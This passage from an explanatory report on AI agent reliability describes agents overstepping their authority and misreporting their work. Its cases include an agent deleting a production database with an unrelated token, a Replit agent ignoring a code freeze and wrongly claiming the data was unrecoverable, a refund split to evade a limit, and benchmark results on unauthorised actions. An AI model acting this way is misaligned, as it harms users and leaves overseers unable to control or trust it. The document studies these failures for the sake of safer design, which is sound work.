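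The judges in that study are old, and newer ones can do much better with the right instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each coding report along with the agent's records. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they told it to split the report into separate claims and look for the kinds of error they had identified, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They caution that their own annotations may share some errors with this method.

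The two studies set different tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But the newer result makes it unlikely that language models are inherently unable to spot false claims. A judge is much more useful when it has the records and a specific list of things to compare than when it is asked a general question about whether the task went well. Even with the records and the list, the judge missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

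### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

The shop could avoid many of these problems if the agent could detect when it was likely to be wrong and hand those cases to a colleague. Researchers test this ability by asking a model to rate its confidence and comparing the ratings with whether its answers were right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes two properties that these tests measure.

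Calibration is the match between confidence and average success. If an agent is well calibrated, the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell its own successes from its failures, whatever the exact percentages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures them as follows, after sorting the tasks into groups by confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

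discrimination = share of all success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence

Suppose two agents each handle 100 refunds and get 80 right. One reports 80% confidence on every refund. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the 20 mistakes. The other reports 60% on every refund it gets right and 50% on every refund it gets wrong. Its calibration error is large, at 0.42, but its discrimination is perfect, so the shop could catch every mistake by reviewing the refunds reported below 55% confidence.

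For the shop, discrimination is therefore more valuable than calibration, and harder to achieve. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on some tasks. Yona and colleagues report that on factual questions without tools, published methods typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 for discrimination. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, it would have had to withhold 52% of its correct answers too. With a score of 0.85, it would still have had to withhold about 28% of them.

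Agents did worse on the 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). After an agent had finished, a fresh copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the code was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
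| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely distinguished working code from broken code. Estimates made before any work had started distinguished them slightly better, though the differences could be chance. One model gave a task a 45% chance of success because it depended on a technical name that was hard to find out. After seeing a plausible solution, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

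Asking the model to look for bugs first made its estimates less optimistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so calibration improved but discrimination didn't. For Claude Opus 4.5, they fell more for bad code than for good code, and discrimination rose to 0.64, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the improvement.

Newer models still have this problem. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight recent models on tasks that an agent carries out step by step in an environment, and had them estimate how much of the task they completed. Their estimates were more accurate after the run than before it, but still generally too high.

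Training can help with some of this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The models became better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but showed little sign of recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. Predicting which tasks it will fail would be useful for an agent like Claude Opus 5 on ThinkingBox, which fails many tasks every time, but much less useful for one like Kimi-K3, which passes most tasks on some attempts and fails them on others.

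Whether a model can recognise a mistake also depends on whether the evidence is in the conversation. When a tool returns "[REDACTED]", the model can see that the value is missing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always reported this once the prompt required a status. But the conversation may not show whether code works or whether a refund has reached the payments table. A better prompt can make the agent more cautious about such claims, but somebody still has to check the records to see whether they are true.

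## Why does an agent act beyond its authority?

The software allowed the shop's agent to refund the kettle on day 41, although the shop had not authorised the refund. The records match what the agent told the customer, so someone would have to compare the delivery date with the policy to notice the problem.

### Permission and authorisation

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes the actions the software permits from the actions assigned to the agent. The agent exceeds its authority when it changes something through an action that is permitted but not assigned.

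For the shop's agent, P includes refunds for any delivered item, on any date. D includes only refunds for damage reported within 30 days, up to €100, after the customer has said yes. Access controls enforce P's limits but not D's.

The same gap exists for people. Kanchi's example is an engineer with access to every live service who restarts another team's service without being asked. The software allows it, but the other team would rightly treat it as an incident. Kanchi thinks organisations can't remove the gap by tightening permissions, because they grant permissions to roles, which change slowly, but assign work as tasks, which can change every hour. That seems too pessimistic for rules a program can check, such as the 30-day limit, but realistic for a rule like "leave other people's work alone".

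A demo rarely shows whether an agent will stay within its authority. The agent typically has credentials only for a test copy, and the order in that copy satisfies the policy. Since the authorised action is also the easiest one, an agent that ignores its limits behaves the same as one that respects them. In production, the agent may run under an account with much wider access, and the only correct response to some requests is to refuse them or hand them over to a colleague.

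### From an obstacle to a shortcut

Suppose a customer wants a refund today for a broken food mixer that cost €140. That is above the agent's refund limit, so the policy requires the agent to escalate, but the escalate tool returns an error because no colleague is on duty until Monday. The refund tool accepts part payments, and the policy doesn't mention splitting a refund. The agent makes two payments of €70, each below the limit, and reports that the customer has the money back.

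The agent met an obstacle on the authorised route and had access to a shortcut that its instructions didn't mention. It treated being able to use the shortcut as permission to use it. One plausible reason is that the model gets no signal when it exceeds its authority. If the system allows a refund that the shop hasn't authorised, it returns the same success message as for any other refund.

Similarly, in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations, although they had been told that real systems were out of reach. Kanchi quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models acted "under the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope".

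Kanchi also tested whether access alone is enough. Two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Each agent's written assignment covered its own release, but the software also let it cancel the other agent's jobs. Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other's release, and whether the agent saw what it would gain. Each model ran 52 times in each condition.

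| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interference not listed (four conditions) | 0 in each | 0 in each | 0 in each |
| Listed, no competition, gain not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, gain stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, gain not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, gain stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tools to interfere throughout, so access alone never led them to do it. They needed to see the option and have a reason to take it. GLM-5 often returned empty text in the unlisted conditions, so its zeros there are weaker evidence, but the other two models show the same pattern.

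Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 episodes. Their objections mostly concerned the harm to the other agent rather than exceeding their assignment, so it's unclear whether they would also stay within their authority when overstepping seems harmless, as with a refund on day 41 for a grateful customer.

### PocketOS

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 apparently found a shortcut without being given a list, a possibility Kanchi doesn't rule out. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

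By this account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Without asking, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

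Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

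Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that an AI agent sent the deletion request with a valid token, which gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although the same action in its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

The two accounts differ on the damage and on the token. Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data was recoverable, and believed the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all of the data. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies off-site. Crane says every Railway token has full access, while Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower access existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the agent had far more permission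 than its owner realised.

Railway could see the request arrive, but presumably not the conversation that led to it. Crane is therefore the only source for the nature of the task, the credential mismatch and the claim that nobody had asked for a deletion. Crane was also considering legal action at the time.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the answer as a confession. The agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusing question, and Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often describe their own work inaccurately. If the explanation is right, the agent was wrong about which data it was deleting and also went beyond its task. If the volume had held only test data, the rental companies would have noticed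 nothing, but the agent would still have used a token issued for another purpose to delete something without being asked.

The answer also quotes a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording doesn't cover deleting a volume at Railway, although its purpose clearly does.

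### When the rule is explicit

The instruction was apparently much clearer at Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was testing the agent in July 2025 and had put the project under a "code and action freeze". The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

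The agent later wrote that it had panicked when queries came back empty, and that it had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. If so, the obstacle was an empty result, which an agent can easily misread. But the agent's claim that it panicked doesn't establish why it ran the command. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The number of records, the terms of the freeze and the agent's statements come from Lemkin's posts. Masad wrote that Replit had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear", which suggests that the company accepted the complaint. Replit then began separating development databases from production ones automatically, so the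 agent probably had direct access to live data.

Nobody can rerun either incident to see how often the agent would do the same thing, but Microsoft's ThinkingBox can rerun an invented hotel booking task. In the task, described in Microsoft's follow-up post on ThinkingBox, a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without the required manager's approval, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that it was done.

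A check for false claims would not have exposed the violation because that message was true, and the traveller had no reason to complain after getting what they wanted. The rule was also explicit, unlike the one at PocketOS.

Microsoft then trained the model further on other tasks, rewarding it when the resulting records were correct. The retrained model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts. Further training can therefore change this behaviour, as clearer instructions can, although a test on one booking is weak evidence of how far the improvement extends.

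### 286 tasks from 44 cases

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases like these into a test called AuthorizationBench, released in October 2026. They collected the cases from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers. For each one, they recorded the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and which actions go beyond the instruction. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix.

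The researchers produced another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. In all 286, the agent can finish without overstepping, and the software doesn't block the unauthorised action. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions, but doesn't say where the limits are unless asked. Four models attempted every task at both low and high reasoning effort (roughly, how much they reason before acting) in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

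The agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another, so the software around the model affects the rate. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% contained an unauthorised action, and a test that checked only for completion would have passed those runs.

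Zhang and colleagues overstate the 19.2% when they interpret it to mean that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. They started from cases in which agents had overstepped, and every task contains some pressure to do it again, which most ordinary requests don't. Other features of the test could make the rate too low, because it counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had specified in advance and each run lasts about five minutes at most. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

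| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised action |
| --- | --- |
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm, or doesn't | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Increasing the reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, which suggests that haste is not the main reason an agent oversteps. A model that reasons for longer can find more reasons to stop, but it can also find more reasons why the shortcut is acceptable.

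The comparison of harms uses 91 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the unauthorised action causes a direct loss, such as leaked data or spent money, in one task but not in the other. The difference in agents' behaviour between the two could be due to chance, so agents in this test don't seem to be much more careful when more is at stake.

The comparison of malicious and ordinary pressure used 87 pairs. Malicious pressure is text planted by an outsider, such as a hidden command or a forged approval. Ordinary pressure includes an authorised route with more steps than the shortcut, an urgent item next to the one the user asked about, or a person without authority who makes the action sound reasonable, such as the polite customer who keeps asking for a refund on day 41.

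Ordinary pressure led all four models to overstep more than planted commands did. Developers train models specifically to resist planted commands, which probably explains part of the difference. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of resisting such commands rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests. Training a model to resist a polite customer is harder because its job is usually to help such customers.

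### When a permitted route is always supposed to exist

An agent might exceed its authority because it can't do the job otherwise. In November 2026, Cao, Zeng and colleagues designed a benchmark to rule out this explanation (*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*). Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorised to take. No attacker is involved. The results of permitted tool calls contain details that make the shortcut look useful, but they don't instruct the agent to take it.

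In one task, a user asks an agent for a follow-up email to a customer. The context already contains the contact record, which is all the agent needs. An agent that oversteps tries to improve the draft by reading the customer's private sales history and searching a manager's mailbox.

The most common way to overstep was collecting too much data, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on 54% of tasks. Using a forbidden tool, expanding the scope of the task and continuing past the intended end each occurred on 16% to 20% of its tasks. Reading a mailbox changes no records, so it falls outside Kanchi's definition and a terminal-state check would miss it, even though the mailbox's owner would object.

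The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs, but only 40% without overstepping. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3%, mainly because it did so little, completing only 27%. Ability doesn't fully explain overstepping, since two Qwen models each completed about 92% of their runs, but one overstepped in 43% and the other in 61%.

In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, task completion and overstepping were unrelated. The test may have been unable to detect a relationship because it included no weak models. Three of its four models completed about 95% of tasks, and the fourth completed 83%.

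For 86% of tasks, at least one model finished at least once without overstepping, so most of the shortcuts were avoidable. However, human reviewers judged the permitted route workable in only 14 of the 20 tasks they checked. That sample is too small to show that the two figures conflict, but some agents may have overstepped because the permitted route was broken.

The rates are much higher than in AuthorizationBench partly because Cao and colleagues automatically accepted a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

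### Are vague instructions to blame?

One could object that an owner who never mentions split refunds or stray tokens has left the decision to the agent. AuthorizationBench gives this objection some support, since five of its 14 kinds of pressure come from the user's own instructions or settings, such as a request that doesn't say where to stop or two requests that conflict.

Even careful readers can disagree about what an instruction covers. In one run, an agent asked to send performance dates to a booking agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer labelled this unauthorised, but the model used to judge the runs did not.

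Better wording would help in cases like these, but it wouldn't have helped with the hotel booking, where the policy already required approval, or at Replit, if Lemkin's account is accurate. Owners also can't forbid a shortcut they don't know about. Crane had no reason to write a rule about deleting data with a token meant for web addresses.

Employers have the same problem with people. Most managers would expect a new colleague at the shop who read "escalate refunds above €100" to understand that paying €70 twice isn't allowed. Vague instructions probably explain some of the overstepping, but not most of the cases described here. The paired comparisons in AuthorizationBench can't show how much vagueness contributes, because they don't compare vague wording with precise wording.

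### The cost of asking

The agent with the broken mixer could have told the customer that a colleague would decide on Monday. An agent that doesn't know its limits can also ask, and the AuthorizationBench results suggest that asking helps. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the type of work.

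This is an association, and asking may not be what reduced the overstepping. Agents might ask more often on tasks where the limit is easy to see, and the adjustment doesn't account for differences between individual tasks. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, because it was always available and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often (in 45.6% of runs), but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least.

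Asking also has a drawback that the test doesn't measure. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a month, and 20 of them need a colleague's decision. If the agent asks about all 1,000, the colleague will answer yes 980 times and may soon approve requests without reading them, including some of the 20 that need a decision. Zhang and colleagues mention this "confirmation fatigue" as one reason to study real users before concluding that asking helps.

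The shop would prefer an agent that asks only about the 20, but that agent would have to recognise when it is near a limit. An agent that pays €70 twice may not realise it should ask. The shop could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by having the software require approval for certain calls.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release partly because of this problem. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations,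 one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions.

An OpenAI test described by Fast Company Middle East checks whether a model goes beyond the authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none of the cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in AuthorizationBench was only about 15%. The same model can therefore get very different results on different tests, and a rate of zero on one test doesn't rule out overstepping elsewhere. OpenAI added a similar warning to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation six days after releasing the model.

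## What does real traffic contain that a demo does not?

In the demo, the customer gave an order number, described one problem and said yes when asked. The payment system replied within a second, and nobody else changed order 4417 in the meantime. None of these conditions is guaranteed with production traffic, meaning the requests that real users send to a deployed system, in their actual variety, sequence and volume.

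### Customers who don't have a script

Many customers leave out something the agent needs. "My kettle's broken" doesn't identify the order, and the account may contain two kettles. Others make mistakes. If a customer types 4471 instead of 4417, and 4471 is somebody else's order number, the lookup succeeds but returns the wrong order.

Customers also change their minds. Someone who has agreed to a refund may ask a minute later for a replacement instead, but refund_order has already run and none of the agent's five tools can take the money back. A single message can also contain several requests, such as a refund for the kettle, a new address for the tea tin and a question about last month's order. If the agent handles only two of the three, its reply can easily sound complete.

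Tests usually replace the customer with a simulated user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. A shop that relied on that simulation would expect the agent to fail about 22% of the time, when it actually failed about 36% of the time with people.

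The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more willing to go along with the agent. Here is how often certain kinds of message came from people and from GPT-4o in the same role:

| Customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

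In one shop task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", the agent failed to find the account, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it answered in full sentences and the conversation took three turns. In an airline task, the agent had the wrong booking. The person kept saying so, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

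The participants may account for some of the gap. They were paid to role-play, and if one misread the task and asked for the wrong thing, the agent could do as it was told and still fail the check of the records. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out careless participants, which will have removed only some of these cases. The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues suspect a similar problem, with the models failing to stick to the task.

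Participants also disagreed with the check, judging 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. They couldn't see the database, so they may have missed some real failures. In other cases, the check may have been too strict.

Telling a simulated user to act more like a person doesn't easily fix this. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal details gradually, push back and get frustrated after errors. In 50 tasks, it became less polite and withheld more at the start, but it expressed less emotion, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

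### A refund that happens twice

Tools are also less predictable than in a demo. Suppose the customer has agreed to the €38 refund and the connection to the payment system fails at a bad moment:

1. The agent calls refund_order for the kettle.
2. The payment system records the refund and sends the money.
3. The reply gets lost on the way back. After 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and gives the model the result "timeout".
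4. The agent calls refund_order again with the same arguments.
5. The payment system receives a valid request and sends another €38.

The tool accepts part payments, so it doesn't reject a further refund for the same item, and the shop's software doesn't compare the total refunded with what the customer paid. The retry was a reasonable guess, because if the original request had failed before reaching the payment system, giving up would have left the customer without a refund.

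The standard remedy is to make the refund idempotent, so that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Paying €38 isn't naturally idempotent, unlike setting an address, so the agent or the harness attaches an idempotency key to the request. This is a unique label, such as "r-81c4", which the payment system stores together with the result. When the retry arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result, including the refund number the agent missed, without paying again.

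Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out what each choice leads to, depending on what really happened to the original request. For the kettle, the outcomes would be:

| Original request | Retry with the same key | Retry with a new key or none | No retry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed before paying | One refund | One refund | No refund |
| Is still running | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |
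| Has already paid | One refund | Two refunds | One refund |

The agent sees the same timeout in all three rows, and only a retry with the same key gives the right result in each.

tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends using one key per decision and reusing it whenever that decision is retried. If the shop built its keys from the customer's name and the amount, a customer with two cracked kettles would get only one refund, because the payment system would mistake the second request for a repeat. The harness also has to store the key somewhere other than memory, or it will send the retry with a new key after a crash.

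### Forty-three tickets

Sometimes the harness retries automatically, before the model receives any error. A technical architect at Red Hat, a software company, describes a support agent built on LangChain, a popular framework for agents. The agent sent a ticketing system a request to open a ticket. The system opened it, but its response timed out, so LangChain retried the request repeatedly. By six in the morning there were 43 duplicate tickets, and each had triggered an automatic email to a customer. The support team spent the morning closing tickets and apologising.

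The architect doesn't name the customer, and the post promotes Red Hat's own platform for running agents. The post says the failure isn't hypothetical but also calls it "the kind of thing that happens", so the story may combine several incidents, though the mechanism is plausible.

The architect is less convincing in saying that LangChain "handled this correctly" and that only the infrastructure was at fault. Retrying is correct for a lookup, but automatically retrying an action that creates something new each time is a mistake without an idempotency key. A cap of three retries would probably have limited the damage to four tickets.

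Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured the effect of such retries. Li simulated services for billing, email, tickets, social media posts, data and software releases, and made requests fail in twelve different ways. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, including actions the agent later reversed. When the harness automatically retried failed calls, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

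### Checking first

A careful agent would look up the order before repeating the refund. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that forces an agent to make this check, which substantially reduced duplicates. But the check helps only if the original request has finished. If the payment system is still processing it, the order shows no refund, the agent tries again, and both requests go through.

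Li's experiment shows how much this matters. It covered nine models from 2026 and earlier, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs. The six strongest models duplicated actions at very different rates depending on the fault:

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the server reported an error | 8% |
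| It was still running and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When a reply was lost, these models nearly always checked before doing anything else, and the check gave them the right answer. But checking misled them when the request was still running. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

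Li proves that no better way of checking would solve the problem of the slow request. If a refund request has timed out and will never run, an agent that always finishes the job must eventually send it again, say within ten minutes. If the request is merely slow and will run after an hour, every lookup during those ten minutes returns what it would have returned if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends it again, and when the original request runs, there are two refunds.

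Waiting before checking works if somebody knows how slow a request can be. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and few customers would wait that long for an answer.

Keys worked much better. In the original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. When Li made keys available for all eleven, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key.

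Agents also caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to look up the result (13%) than when they had one (28% to 31%). Without a lookup, they usually asked a person. A lookup that misses recent changes can therefore be worse than none, because the agent relies on it.

These percentages cover only runs in which something had already gone wrong, so they don't estimate how often a shop would pay twice. They may also be too low for ordinary instructions, because each task ended with a request to do everything exactly once. Without that request, the weaker models' duplicates rose from 29% to 51% for faults that a lookup could settle. Li's refund tool is naturally idempotent, so it couldn't produce the double kettle refund. The shop could get a similar result for full refunds by having refund_order reject any item already recorded as refunded.

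It's also safer for the harness to manage keys than for the model to. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, a valid key for its retry and then showed it an unrelated one. Luna used the right key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt described the unrelated key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models from the same family chose correctly every time.

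### When the tools are busy

During a sale, the shop's agent may call the payment system from hundreds of conversations at once. Most services have a rate limit, a cap on how many requests they accept in a given time. An agent that exceeds it receives an error, often with the number of seconds to wait.

This is one of the easier faults to handle, because the service has clearly refused the request, so a retry can't cause a second payment. In Li's tests, errors that plainly meant "not done", including rate limits and outages, led to duplicates in 0.4% of runs. But a model can't wait by itself, because the loop continues as soon as the model responds. Li gave the agents a tool for waiting, which many harnesses lack. Without one, the shop's agent may repeat the call at once, use up its allowed turns, or tell the customer it can't help.

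The right response depends on the fault. Retrying may work after a rate limit but won't fix a badly formed argument. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared a harness that only retries with one that chooses its response by the type of failure. With a single recovery attempt allowed, the retry-only harness completed 85.3% of tasks and the other completed 94.0%. The tests were mostly scripted and no live model chose the tools, so they are better evidence that matching the response to the fault helps than of how much it helps.

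Slow tools are more dangerous than tools that reject requests. Suppose a refund normally takes two seconds but takes 40 during the sale, and the harness stops waiting after 30. The agent sees a timeout ten seconds before the refund goes through. In Li's experiment, the strongest models duplicated the action more than half the time in this situation, and heavy traffic makes it common. A presenter who is the only user of a test system will probably never see it. Load can also slightly change what the model writes, through the rounding differences that Thinking Machines measured.

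### Two conversations about one order

Deployed agents also handle many conversations at once, and two conversations may concern the same records. For example, a couple who share an account might both write to the shop about the cracked kettle.

| Time | First conversation | Second conversation | Kettle in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | Agent looks up order 4417 | | Delivered |
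| 10:00:20 | | Agent looks up order 4417 | Delivered |
| 10:00:50 | Customer says yes, agent refunds €38 | | Refunded |
| 10:01:10 | | Partner says yes, agent refunds €38 | Refunded twice |

Each agent followed the policy, and either conversation alone would have been fine. No call failed, and an idempotency key wouldn't have helped, because each conversation would have had its own key.

The cause is an outdated lookup. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a value an agent has read stays unchanged in its context, and the agent keeps treating it as true until something makes it look again. Ordinary programs have the same weakness, but a database transaction typically lasts milliseconds, while an agent takes seconds or minutes between reading and writing. In the shop, that includes the time the customer takes to answer.

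Conflicting changes can also erase each other. Say one partner asks for the tea tin to go to a new address while the other swaps it for a larger one. If change_order saves a complete copy of the order, the swap restores the old address and the parcel goes there. Database engineers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the underlying conflict as two agents reading the same version of a record and both writing to it, without either rereading it after the first write.

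Lyu and colleagues recorded a subtler case on a live server cluster. One agent was assigned to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software. It found three. A few seconds later, another agent copied one of them, still faulty, to prepare a trial release. The first agent then repaired its three services, and both agents reported success. The faulty copy remained, ready to receive real users at the next release. A rule against editing the same record wouldn't have prevented this, because the two agents had changed different things. If either agent had started after the other finished, the copy would not have had the fault.

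In ten workloads that the researchers built to provoke such conflicts, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. The shop would do far better, since most customers only deal with their own orders. But some records, such as stock counts, are shared, so two agents could each see one kettle left and promise it to different customers.

*Position* (2026) notes that databases have had remedies for decades and calls for agent developers to adopt them. One is to lock a record while somebody is working on it, but this is slow with agents. In the CoAgent tests, locks led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents blocked each other, and the work finished only 4% faster than if the agents had taken turns. In the shop, a lock would also have to last until the customer replied.

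A version number would suit the shop better. Each order would have one that goes up with every change, and refund_order would run only if the agent supplied the current number. At 10:01:10 the second agent would get an error, look up the order again and find that the kettle had already been refunded. The tool has to check the version number before it pays. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that payments and emails can't be rolled back the way a database change can.

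### The same agent, months later

An agent that handled the kettle correctly in March may fail in June without anyone at the shop having touched it.

The payment provider may change its interface. If it renames a field, the call fails with an error message, which the agent can often use to correct its arguments. A change that produces no error is worse. If the provider starts reading amounts in cents instead of euros, a request to refund 38 pays the customer €0.38 but looks like a success because it returns a refund number.

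The shop also changes. Suppose it starts selling tea by subscription, with twelve monthly deliveries under one order number. A customer asks to cancel the May delivery. The description of cancel_order still reads "cancels everything in an order that hasn't shipped", so the agent ends the whole subscription. The tool worked as described, but nobody had written the description with subscriptions in mind.

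A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

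Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and sometimes removed the most likely next token from the model's options. That could have been serious for the shop, because if the software dropped "refund" just as the model was about to name a tool, "cancel" might be the most likely option left. The fault came and went depending on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

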